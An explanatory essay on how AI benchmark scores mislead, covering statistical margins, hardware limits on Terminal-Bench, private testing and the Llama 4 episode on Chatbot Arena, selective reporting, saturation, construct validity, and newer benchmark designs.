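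Suppose model A solves 400 of 500 tasks and model B solves 380, a lead of 4 points. Treating the scores as if they came from separate tests gives a 95% margin of error of plus or minus 5.1 points on the lead, so it could be luck. But both models took the same test, so their results can be compared task by task. If A alone solved 50 tasks, B alone solved 30, and the two had the same result on the other 420, the margin for the same 4-point lead falls to plus or minus 3.5 points, and the lead is probably real.

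Wang, a researcher at Meta, measured how much pairing and averaging help on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. If one compares only totals from single runs, a typical pair of models that each solve about half the problems must differ by 11 points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the results problem by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and so does averaging over many runs. Doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4 points, because pairing removes much of the variation in difficulty and averaging removes the luck of individual runs.

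Readers of a launch table usually can't do this because they see only the totals. Wang gives a rule of thumb based on comparisons of many pairs of models. When each model has attempted every task once, the standard error of the gap between two similar models' scores is usually about the same as that of one model's score. On SWE-bench Verified, with scores near 80%, a lead of less than about 3.5 points could therefore be due to chance.

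### When the machine changes the score

Unlike random variation, hardware can affect a score the same way on every run. If one company's machines have too little memory, averaging a hundred runs won't reveal the problem. Hardware hardly matters when a model answers a multiple-choice question, but it can matter on an agentic benchmark, where the model has to install software, run programs and wait for the results.

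Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, published in February 2026, describes a problem the company found while setting up Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic's scores didn't match the public leaderboard, and as many as 6% of tasks were failing because of faults in the test system, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Each task runs in a container, a closed-off environment with its own share of memory and processing power, and the benchmark recommends how much of each to provide. Anthropic's system treated the recommended amounts as both a guaranteed minimum and a hard limit, so a brief spike in memory use could shut down a container in the middle of a task. The company that hosted the leaderboard's runs let containers exceed the limit temporarily.

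Anthropic then ran the benchmark with the same Claude model, harness and tasks at six settings, from strict enforcement of the recommended amounts to no limit. Infrastructure errors caused 5.8% of attempts to fail at the strictest setting and 0.5% without limits. The pass rate was 6 percentage points higher without limits than at the strictest setting.

Fewer crashes explain only part of that gain. When Anthropic raised the limit to three times the recommended amount, errors dropped to 2.1%, but the pass rate changed by no more than chance could explain. Most attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Between three times the recommended amount and no limit, errors fell by another 1.6 points while the pass rate rose by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that rise would remain unexplained.

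The rest came from solutions that need a lot of memory. One task is to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical description of how several variables depend on each other. Some models start by installing a large set of data-science software, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics themselves with Python's built-in tools, which takes far less memory. Extra memory fixes problems with the test up to about three times the recommended amount. Beyond that, it makes the test easier, especially for models that tend to use memory-intensive tools. A customer with small servers might prefer the version with the tight limit, but scores from the two versions can't be compared.

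The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Anthropic ran 227 of the tasks ten times each and found that providing five times the usual memory raised the pass rate by 1.54 percentage points.

Anthropic advises readers to doubt any lead below 3 points on an agentic benchmark until they know the models ran on matching set-ups. It based that figure on Terminal-Bench, where moderate changes in resources moved scores by just under 2 points, on top of ordinary statistical margins of 1 to 2 points. Those statistical margins are too small for a test of 89 tasks if the tasks are treated as a sample from a larger set. At a pass rate of 65%, the standard error for a single run is then about 5 points, even without any difference in hardware. Three points is therefore better treated as a minimum, and on a short test a much larger lead may not show that one model is better.

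### Evidence from other companies' models

Anthropic found the same pattern in several of its own models, though the size of the effect varied. It said other companies' models seemed to behave similarly, but that it hadn't tested them rigorously. Gupta and colleagues provide some of the missing evidence by running models from several companies on Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the benchmark's memory and time limits, and then without them.

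| Model | With limits | Without limits | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 73.9% | 83.1% | 9.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.6% | 79.1% | 6.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 62.7% | 74.6% | 11.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 76.0% | 3.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.6% | 66.3% | 2.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 52.4% | 56.4% | 4.0 |

GPT-5.2 scored about a point below Gemini 3 Flash with the limits and 8 points above it without them. Gupta and colleagues caution against using their results to rank companies. Each score has a margin of error of about 4 points, not counting variation from the choice of tasks, and most of the gains came from a handful of tasks that repeatedly timed out. But the effect isn't limited to Claude and varies between models, so a generous limit can change rankings as well as raise scores.

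Because this study removed the memory and time limits together, it can't separate their effects. Time alone can matter a great deal. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 had run out of time. Under the normal time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in Codex than in the plainer harness Terminus-2. Most of that gap disappeared when the researchers allowed up to 32 times as long, because Codex had mainly made the model faster.

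A time limit also makes a score depend on how busy the model's servers are. Anthropic noticed that pass rates seemed to change with the time of day, and suspected that models respond more slowly when traffic is heavy. This explanation is plausible because Gupta and colleagues saw in their logs that slow responses and repeated requests used up time the model needed for the task. But Anthropic never measured the time-of-day effect, so evaluators shouldn't adjust scores for it. A company can avoid the problem by reserving machines for its own tests, which outside evaluators can't easily do.

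### New limits for Terminal-Bench

Anthropic recommended that benchmarks set a guaranteed amount of memory and a separate, higher limit, close enough together that scores at the two levels differ by no more than chance would explain. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, it suggested a limit of three times the recommended amount. Anthropic used that limit when it reported Opus 4.6's score in February, according to a note in Buchanan and colleagues' paper.

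Version 4.0 of Terminal-Bench, released in August, adopted the underlying method. Its developers say they first ran the tasks with far more time, memory and processing power than they expected models to need, then looked for a reasonable setting that left the scores unchanged. Every task now has an eight-hour time limit, which leading models rarely or never reach, although Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes did. Timeouts and errors are less common than in version 3.0, and most remaining errors are refusals or answers that exceed the model's output limit.

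Gian Segato, who wrote Anthropic's study, also devised the method and ran the calibration for Terminal-Bench. An employee of one competitor therefore helped set the conditions for all of them, and an Anthropic model benefited from the new version. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Fable 5 by 34.4% to 33.8% on version 3.0, but Fable 5 leads by 44.5% to 37.3% on version 4.0. This is weak evidence of bias, because the developers also revised about 20 tasks and removed eight, including two because of refusals, and the new limits may have had little to do with the change. The developers publish the data from their runs, so outsiders can investigate, and OpenAI also helps pay for the leaderboard.

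Better limits do not reduce the error that comes from choosing a small number of tasks. The new version cut the test from 74 tasks to 66, which made this error about 6% larger.

Developers can also ignore a benchmark's limits when they run it themselves. The *Sage S2.1 Flash Technical Report* (November 2026) gives a Terminal-Bench 2.1 score from runs that allowed 12 times the normal time for each task, up to 12 hours. It compares this score with GPT-6 Astra's from the official leaderboard.

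## Choosing which results to publish

*Selective publication* means deciding which results to release after seeing them. If a company publishes only the scores it likes, its table of results is misleading even if it measured every score correctly, on sound tasks and matching hardware.

A company can select which results to publish in several ways. It can test many versions of a model privately and reveal only the best result. It can use different versions for different tests, so that no single model achieved all the advertised scores. It can report only the benchmarks that make its model look good. It can also report internal tests that outsiders can't check, so readers can't tell what else the company ran.

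### From votes to ratings

Most of the evidence on private versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Its operator went by LMArena in 2025 and is now called Arena. A user types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then shows the models' names.

Ranking models by their share of wins would be unfair, because some face stronger opponents than others. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. It gives each model *i* a positive strength π*ᵢ* and assumes that the chance of *i* beating *j* is

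π*ᵢ*/(π*ᵢ* + π*ⱼ*)

A program then finds the strengths that make the recorded votes most likely. The published rating is the logarithm of a model's strength, scaled as in chess so that a 400-point lead means ten times the strength. A model should therefore win about 64% of its battles against one rated 100 points lower, and about 51% against one rated 10 points lower.

A rating has a random error because the votes are only a sample of users' preferences. Against evenly matched opponents, and ignoring ties, the standard error after *n* votes is about 350/√*n* points. That is roughly 11 points after 1,000 votes, 10 after 1,200 and 6 after 3,000.

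### Why the best of many looks too good

If a company enters ten equally good versions of a model, and each rating has a standard error of 10 points, chance will raise some ratings and lower others. These errors tend to cancel out across all ten, but the company publishes only the highest rating, which chance probably raised. On average, the largest of ten random errors is 1.54 times the standard error (assuming a normal distribution), so the published rating should be about 15 points too high.

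| Equally good versions tested | Expected excess, in standard errors | Excess if the error is 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 22 |

A model with a 20-point advantage wins only about 53% of its battles. Few users would notice that difference, but it can move the model several places up a crowded leaderboard.

In practice, the versions differ in quality, so some of the winner's lead is real. If their true ratings also vary by about 10 points, the best of ten should score about 22 points above the average version. Half of that lead is luck, and the other half comes from the company finding a better model. Choosing a model this way is sensible, but advertising the score that decided the choice is a problem, because a fair measurement needs new votes.

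### The Leaderboard Illusion

In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) investigated how companies used private testing on Chatbot Arena. They combined data on 2 million battles and 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. The public data left out private versions, so they also collected about 5,800 battles from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who had made them, and attributed a model to a company if it consistently named that company.

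Using this method, they found 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on a separate leaderboard for images. Google had 10, and academic laboratories had none. These counts are approximate because a model may be wrong about who made it. The three months also included the run-up to Meta's launch, so other companies may have tested just as many versions at other times.

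The researchers couldn't see the ratings of Meta's private versions, so they ran a small experiment. They entered two identical copies of a model called Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B, scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

Private testing also gives companies data. Each battle sends a real user's prompt to the company whose model is answering, so a company with more models on the site, or models that appear more often, sees more of what users ask. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 41 fully open-source models had received 8.9% combined. On some days, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of battles, while the highest figure for a model from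 Reka, a small start-up, was 3.3%.

This data is useful partly because users repeat prompts. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025. To measure the benefit, the researchers trained three copies of a small model on different amounts of Arena data, keeping the total amount of training the same. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with an AI judge comparing each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the copy with 30% Arena data won 42.7%, and the copy with 70% won 49.9%. The gain didn't carry over to MMLU, a test of general knowledge, where scores fell slightly from 66.5% without Arena data to 64.4% with 30% and 65.9% with 70%.

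Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. They began the study after noticing that one of Cohere's models appeared in fewer battles than rival models did. LMArena also had an interest in the dispute because, according to its *FAQ*, it supports itself by selling evaluations to businesses, developers and AI laboratories.

### The dispute with LMArena

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* rejected several of these findings, objecting mainly to the size of the effect. It estimated the gain from private testing at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrived. The researchers' simulation had produced much larger gains. The main text of their revised paper gives a gain of about 50 points from testing 20 versions, but a summary box gives about 100 points from only 10 versions.

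LMArena was right that the simulated figures depend on how much the researchers assumed the versions would vary. A gain of 50 points from 20 versions requires scores with a standard deviation of about 27 points, far more than luck alone would produce after 3,000 votes. Much of the simulated gain must therefore come from real differences between versions. LMArena's figure of 11 points is close to what the formulas above give for luck alone (about 14). The two sides were largely measuring different things, and LMArena's figure is the better estimate of how much private testing inflates a rating.

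But new votes may not remove this inflation quickly. If a model's private votes still count after its release, a score inflated by luck over 3,000 private votes would keep three-fifths of that inflation after 2,000 new ones.

LMArena also objected that the identical copies' scores, 1,069 and 1,052, had overlapping margins of error and so were consistent with equal quality. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a company that could keep the higher score and discard the lower one would gain from this noise. The gap between the two versions of the larger model is harder to attribute to noise alone.

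LMArena replied that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a fixed test with an AI judge, whereas LMArena's leaderboard uses live prompts and human votes. The researchers had chosen ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the leaderboard's. But that correlation describes models in general, and a model trained on Arena data might gain more on ArenaHard than it does with human voters. The experiment gives good reason to think the data helps, but it doesn't show how many rating points the data adds.

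The two sides also disagreed about open models. LMArena accused the researchers of counting only fully open-source models and said that all open models together made up 40.9%. The revised paper adds 29.7% for models whose weights (the numbers a model learns in training) are public but whose training data or code may not be, for a total of 38.6%, so little disagreement remains.

It is harder to tell whether LMArena favoured large companies. LMArena said that, under a policy it had published in March 2024, any provider could test as many versions as its capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere in 2025. But it also promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that all providers could test multiple versions, which suggests that the existing policy hadn't made this clear and that some companies may not have known they could.

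The researchers stood by their main conclusion. Sara Hooker, a co-author and then Cohere's vice-president of research, told BetaKit that the leaderboard had shown "a clear pattern of unreliability in rankings." In the revised paper, their main demands were still that LMArena publish the score of every version it tests and limit how many versions a company can test at once, perhaps to three.

### What changed in the rules

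LMArena did neither. Instead, in 2025, it began marking a released model's score as "provisional" until the model had collected 2,000 fresh votes, if the company had tested more than ten versions in parallel. By April 2026, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a similar label applied to any model with votes from before its release, however many versions the company had tested. The newer rule covers more models but is less precise, since it requires only "enough" fresh votes.

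Arena now also keeps a public list of the models it has retired from battles. Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing, although LMArena officially listed only 47 as retired. Removing models can distort the ratings because users' prompts change over time. If a model is removed before Russian prompts become common, for example, its rating is still based on the old mix.

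Companies can still test multiple versions anonymously and receive the results privately, and only the version they release gets a public score. Readers don't know how many versions a company tried, so they can't estimate how much of a rating is luck. Arena also still shares conversations from these tests with the companies to help them improve their models.

### Llama 4

In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its second place on Chatbot Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had earned that ranking with "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version adapted for conversation, not the model it released. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta labeled the version experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model.

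LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental model's battles. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the model's answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted the ratings for length and formatting, the model fell to fifth. LMArena then tested the public version, which ranked 32nd. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to voters.

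The drop from 2nd to 32nd exaggerates the difference in quality, since many of the models in between had nearly the same score. The public version was respectable, placing 15th of 101 at its release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which ranks models by their results on many benchmarks. Fresh votes for the experimental version wouldn't have corrected the misleading ranking, because it came from testing a model that customers couldn't get, not from luck.

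Arena's rules now require a company that wants a score published before release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can retest it.

Some critics went further and accused Meta of training Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, then head of generative AI at Meta, replied that this was "simply not true and we would never do that", and blamed the model's uneven performance on early technical problems with the services running it. His denial may well be accurate, but a company can also mislead people by testing one version of a model and releasing another, even if it trained neither on test questions.

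In January 2026, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit". Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as saying the team "used different models for different benchmarks to give better results".

LeCun was describing the work of a team he did not lead. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he had said he'd had almost nothing to do with Meta's language models since the original Llama. He was also leaving to start a company based on a different approach, and he considers language models a dead end on the way to superintelligence. He may have heard what happened from colleagues, but his quoted remarks don't identify which benchmarks were affected or by how much. Meta acknowledged using the experimental version on Chatbot Arena, which supports his claim there,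 but the claim remains unconfirmed for any other benchmark.

### The tests that companies highlight

A company can gain a similar advantage with a single, unaltered model by choosing which benchmarks to show. Suppose two equally good models take 20 tests. Each should score higher on about ten, so each company can publish a table of accurate scores in which its model leads on every test shown.

*Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) recorded every benchmark that 11 leading developers highlighted when they announced new models in 2025. It found 231 benchmarks across 139 releases. Of these benchmarks, 63.2% were highlighted by only one developer each, and 38.5% appeared in just one release. Even the most common, the mathematics test AIME 2025, appeared in fewer than half of the announcements.

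Developers also described the same test in different ways. LiveCodeBench was designed to measure coding ability, but only 53.7% of the announcements that used it presented it that way. DeepSeek and Mistral presented it as a test of reasoning, and xAI once used it to show "Cost-efficient Intelligence". A reader who compares two companies' "reasoning" scores might therefore be comparing results from unrelated tests.

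Developers wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks on which they reported their own models' results, and OpenAI created 10 of those. A company that writes a test can choose tasks that suit its products, even if it doesn't intend to favour its own model.

This study shows that companies have a great deal of freedom to choose which results to announce, and that readers can rarely compare rival models on the same tests. It doesn't prove that companies hid bad results, because Baack and colleagues could see only what the companies chose to announce. The researchers also left out system cards, which usually report more results than an announcement does. Some of the variety in tests has innocent explanations, since the sample includes models that generate images, audio or video, which take different tests from a chatbot, and developers often adopt new benchmarks when old ones become too easy.

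None of the 231 benchmarks in the announcements measured safety, such as bias or resistance to malicious instructions. Companies more often report safety results in their system cards, but they may choose only a few tests there too. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) found that when a company assessed bias in releases from April 2025 to March 2026, it used BBQ, a test whose results Anthropic had once misread, either alone or with one other test.

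Baack and colleagues also suggest that criticism of a benchmark does little to reduce its popularity. In July 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse reported that published research contradicted about 29% of the answers it checked in the chemistry and biology sections of Humanity's Last Exam. More than 60% of the test's mentions that year came after the report. This is fairly weak evidence, since about half of the mentions would have come in the second half of the year anyway, but companies didn't abandon the test.

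### Tests that only the company can see

A benchmark that a company wrote can be public. OpenAI published BrowseComp, for instance, and its competitors report scores on it. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) uses the term "private evaluation" for tests in which the evaluator hides some or all of the process. Launches in 2026 included tests that varied in how much of the process was hidden.

Google ran Gemini 3.5 Flash on public tasks but used an internal harness. Fable 5.1's scores on Cursor's benchmark also came from a private test, though the test at least did not belong to the model's developer. OpenAI's exploit test for GPT-6 Astra was entirely its own, so when the test produced two different scores for GPT-5.6 Sol, readers had to rely on OpenAI to explain why.

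The best argument for secret tests is that their answers don't spread across the web and into training data. Internal tests can also be closer to the work customers want done, since a company can build them from its own code or from problems its staff recently faced. Some test material, such as working attacks on software, would be harmful to publish. A company that relied only on public benchmarks would know less about its own models.

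But secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults. Researchers could question OpenAI's estimate for SWE-Bench Pro and find tests that were too strict or too lenient only because they had the tasks. Internal benchmarks probably contain similar faults, since expert review didn't prevent them in FrontierMath.

Keeping a test secret also helps much less when the same company writes the test and trains the model. Its researchers can run the test after every change and keep whatever raises the score. Even though the model never sees an answer, after dozens of rounds the company has chosen a version that suits those tasks, just as it might by testing 27 versions on Chatbot Arena. To prevent this, the company would have to use the test sparingly and keep it away from the people developing the model, and outsiders can't tell whether it did.

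An internal test can be a sound defence against contamination, but it becomes a way to avoid scrutiny when a company uses the result to advertise a model. To keep answers out of training data, the company has to hide the tasks, but it can still publish how many there are, how the grader works, how often it ran the test, and which models did badly.

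## Tests that become too easy, and what replaces them

A score is of little use if the test is too easy (saturation) or measures something narrower than its name suggests (weak construct validity), even if the company runs the test fairly and publishes every result. A test can have either fault without the other.

*Measuring what Matters*, the 2025 review of construct validity, judges GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems for schoolchildren, to be a generally valid measure of grade-school mathematics. But the test is saturated. Leading models now solve nearly all of it, so it can't tell them apart. Humanity's Last Exam still leaves room for improvement, with the best Claude model in OpenAI's September 2026 launch table scoring 65.0%, but its name overstates what a set of academic questions can show. When Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4%, Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reported that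 experts did not take this as a sign of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people in every area.

Saturation is easy to see in the scores, but weak construct validity may not show up there. Detecting it requires examining the tasks or comparing the results with other evidence.

### How quickly tests run out

The top score on SWE-Bench Pro passed 80% within eight months. Progress in mathematics has been similarly fast. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, high-school mathematics was still a challenge for AI in mid-2024, but by the end of 2025 AI systems were solving problems designed to be solvable only by top human experts.

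Humanity's Last Exam was itself a replacement for tests that had become too easy. Its developers, CAIS and Scale AI, explain in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) that models had scored above 90% on MMLU, which limited what anyone could learn from it. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions to the new exam. The University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) says the organisers tried each question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly. GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025.

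This filter makes a test look harder than it is. If a model gets a certain kind of question right half the time, about half of those questions survive one screening, and the model will then get half of the survivors right on a retake without having improved. The filter also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, which may be one reason FutureHouse found so many doubtful answers in the exam's chemistry and biology sections.

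When models score close to 100%, small gaps between their scores are hard to interpret. On a test of 500 tasks, a model that scores 98% fails ten and one that scores 99% fails five. A customer would care a lot about halving the number of errors, but a difference of five tasks could easily be luck, and a few mistakes in the answer key could hide a real difference.

### Why METR finds ability harder to measure

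METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure designed to have no fixed ceiling. It times skilled people on a range of tasks, runs models on the same tasks, and estimates each model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model completes with a 50% success rate. A time horizon can in principle grow forever, but to measure it METR needs tasks long enough for the best models to fail.

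In early 2026, METR began to run short of tasks hard enough to test the best models. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that most of its original tasks took people eight hours or less. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra gave three reasons for the uncertainty: the set of tasks was nearly saturated, METR had far fewer very long tasks than short ones, and for the long tasks it had more often guessed than measured how much time a person would need.

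The lower end of the interval is a little under half the estimate, while the upper end is more than five times it. METR could therefore be fairly confident that Opus 4.6 was good at five-hour tasks, but it could hardly put an upper limit on what the model could do.

In a November update, METR reported that models' abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). METR had by then added longer tasks, and the best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on the ones with checkable answers.

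Longer tasks cost more to prepare, so testing becomes more expensive as models improve. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the LessWrong forum, says that many academics were shocked in 2024 when GPQA, the set of graduate-level science questions, cost about $100,000 to create. It estimates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and easily cost over a million dollars, not including the work of writing the tasks. If METR saves money by estimating how long the tasks take people instead of timing them, its measurements become less reliable.

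METR also added open-ended tasks that software can't grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Tasks like these leave models plenty of room to improve, but the results depend on the taste of a few reviewers, who have to spend time on each new model.

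### When a danger test stops ruling anything out

Saturation is a bigger problem for safety tests than for benchmarks used in marketing. A company typically tests for a dangerous ability with a task that is easier than the real one. If the model fails despite a serious effort to elicit its best performance, it probably can't do the real task either. If it passes, the company learns very little about whether it can do the real task.

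Claude Opus 4.6 saturated most of Anthropic's automated tests for autonomous AI research, according to the model's system card, so the tests were no longer useful for ruling out the next level of ability. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees instead. None of them thought the model could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The model had also saturated Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

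The survey of 16 Anthropic employees is weaker evidence than a test that the model clearly failed. The sample was small, everyone in it worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and nobody outside the company could repeat the survey. Still, people who work with a model every day may well know more about its weaknesses than a benchmark can show.

A company can also assume a danger is real when its tests can't rule it out, as OpenAI did with Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks. This is safer, but the company may take expensive precautions that turn out to be unnecessary.

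### Whether the test measures what its name says

*Measuring what Matters*, the largest review of construct validity, suggests that many benchmarks are vague about what they measure. The review started from 46,114 papers presented at six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, most of them between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model, then screened these, leaving 522 for 29 expert reviewers to check by hand. The final set contained 445 benchmarks.

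Of these benchmarks, 78.2% defined the ability they meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a definition that most experts would accept. Just over half (53.4%) offered any evidence that they measured the intended ability, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models. Fewer than one in ten used complete tasks from real work.

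These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and two reviewers who independently assessed the same 46 papers agreed only moderately. The review also leaves out tests that companies release without peer review and includes no papers from after 2024, so it doesn't cover Humanity's Last Exam or most of the tests in recent launch tables. Still, only very large errors could turn 16% into a majority.

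A test can be narrower than it looks, and the review gives AIME as an example. The organisers of this American mathematics competition don't allow calculators, so they choose numbers that are easy to work with. A model's AIME score therefore doesn't predict how well it would handle problems with larger numbers. GSM8K has a similar weakness because its problems test reading comprehension as well as reasoning, and the review recommends measuring the two separately. A high GSM8K score is good evidence that a model can solve school word problems, but weaker evidence of "logical reasoning" in general.

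METR's time horizons have a validity problem too, because the usual calculation assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models using a more flexible curve. The difficulty for AI barely changed between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Time horizons still separate weaker models from stronger ones, but equal steps on METR's chart don't represent equal gains in ability.

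Benchmarks as a group may also overstate AI progress, because test makers prefer tasks that software can grade. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check and therefore easy to train on. Epoch cautions that progress may not have sped up elsewhere. METR's results fit this pattern.

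### Five replacements

Test makers have tried at least five designs to keep tests from expiring. Most of them protect better against one fault than another.

| Design | Example | Protection against leaks | Protection against saturation | Can outsiders check the tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret tasks written by experts | GDPval | Good while the tasks stay secret | Weak | Only the public part |
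| Task set revised as models improve | Terminal-Bench | Keepers remove leaked tasks | Good while the work continues | Yes |
| Time-stamped tasks | LiveCodeBench | Good for tasks newer than the model | Weak | Yes |
| Easy questions, asked repeatedly | Humanity's First Exam | Good for the hidden part | Moderate | About a fifth of them |
| Unsolved research problems | FrontierMath: Open Problems | Very good | Very good | Yes |

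*Secret expert tasks* most directly address the complaint that benchmarks don't resemble real work. For GDPval, OpenAI had experienced professionals from 44 occupations write tasks based on their own jobs, such as drafting a legal brief. Other professionals then compare the model's work with a human expert's without knowing which is which. OpenAI published 220 of the 1,320 tasks and kept the rest private. The method is expensive because it needs experts both to write the tasks and to judge the answers. Its main weakness is that OpenAI owns the test and competes on it.

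*Revised task sets* replace or remove tasks that are no longer useful. Terminal-Bench 4.0 dropped two tasks because every current model its developers considered had solved them five times out of five, and another two because their solutions had become public. Its version numbers indicate how to treat old results. If the first number changes, testers must run the models again; if the second changes, they need only regrade the old answers; and if the third changes, the old scores still stand.

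This is cheaper than building a new test, but somebody has to maintain the test indefinitely and pay for the new runs. Scores from different versions also can't be compared directly. If a model had solved 37 of 74 tasks, removing two that every model solves would lower its score from 50% to 48.6%, and a reader might think that models were getting worse.

*Time-stamped tasks* address leaked questions, but they don't stop a test from becoming too easy. LiveCodeBench collects new problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared, so testers can limit a model's test to problems published after its training data ends. The contest organisers do most of the expensive work, but they write for human contestants, so the problems don't get harder as models improve. Contest puzzles also resemble only a small part of a programmer's job.

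Repeated easy questions test whether a model can avoid mistakes, not whether it can do something difficult. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google DeepMind released on November 24, has 544 prompts that most people could answer. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in families of four closely related questions, and each model answers them repeatedly.

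The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right, and each solved every family at least once, so by the usual standard the test was saturated on the day it came out. But when the researchers gave credit only for families that a model answered correctly every time, the same five models averaged 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the share of families solved at least once was 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points higher than the share solved every time. Questions about what a picture showed accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and letting models think for longer helped much less with these than with questions about text.

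A stricter scoring rule can make a saturated test useful again without new tasks. It also suits customers who want to automate work, because small error rates add up. If mistakes are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time (0.97⁴).

The strict measure may soon become too easy as well, because the best model already scores 92.4% on it. Google DeepMind is looking for more questions through a three-week public contest that offers $50,000 in prizes for tasks that leading models still get wrong (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

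The scores also don't show how often models fail at everyday questions in general, since the test's questions, like those in Humanity's Last Exam, were chosen because models failed them. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models got it wrong in four attempts and people would find the failure absurd.

### Unsolved problems as tests

Epoch AI's new benchmark contains only unsolved math problems, so there are no answers to leak and no answer key that could be wrong. Epoch AI sorts the problems by importance with help from an editorial board of mathematicians. Its *About FrontierMath: Open Problems* describes AI's recent discoveries as an "existence proof" that AI can contribute to research, but adds that not all mathematical results are equally significant.

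First Proof, an independent challenge, took a related approach, using problems that eleven leading mathematicians had encountered in their own research. One of the experts behind it, Daniel Spielman of Yale University, complained in Scientific American's *Mathematicians issue a major challenge to AI* that nearly all papers about using language models in mathematics came from the companies that make them, which "comes across as a bit of an advertisement." According to the article, a problem thought to be unsolved may also have a forgotten proof in the literature, which a model could find and present as new, as happened with one result from the company Axiom Math.

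Unsolved problems are better for showing what AI can do than for ranking models. Once one model has solved a problem and its developer has published the proof, the next model may have been trained on it, so the problem no longer allows a fair comparison between the two. Companies also have little reason to announce how many problems their models failed to solve, and without that number readers can't work out a pass rate.

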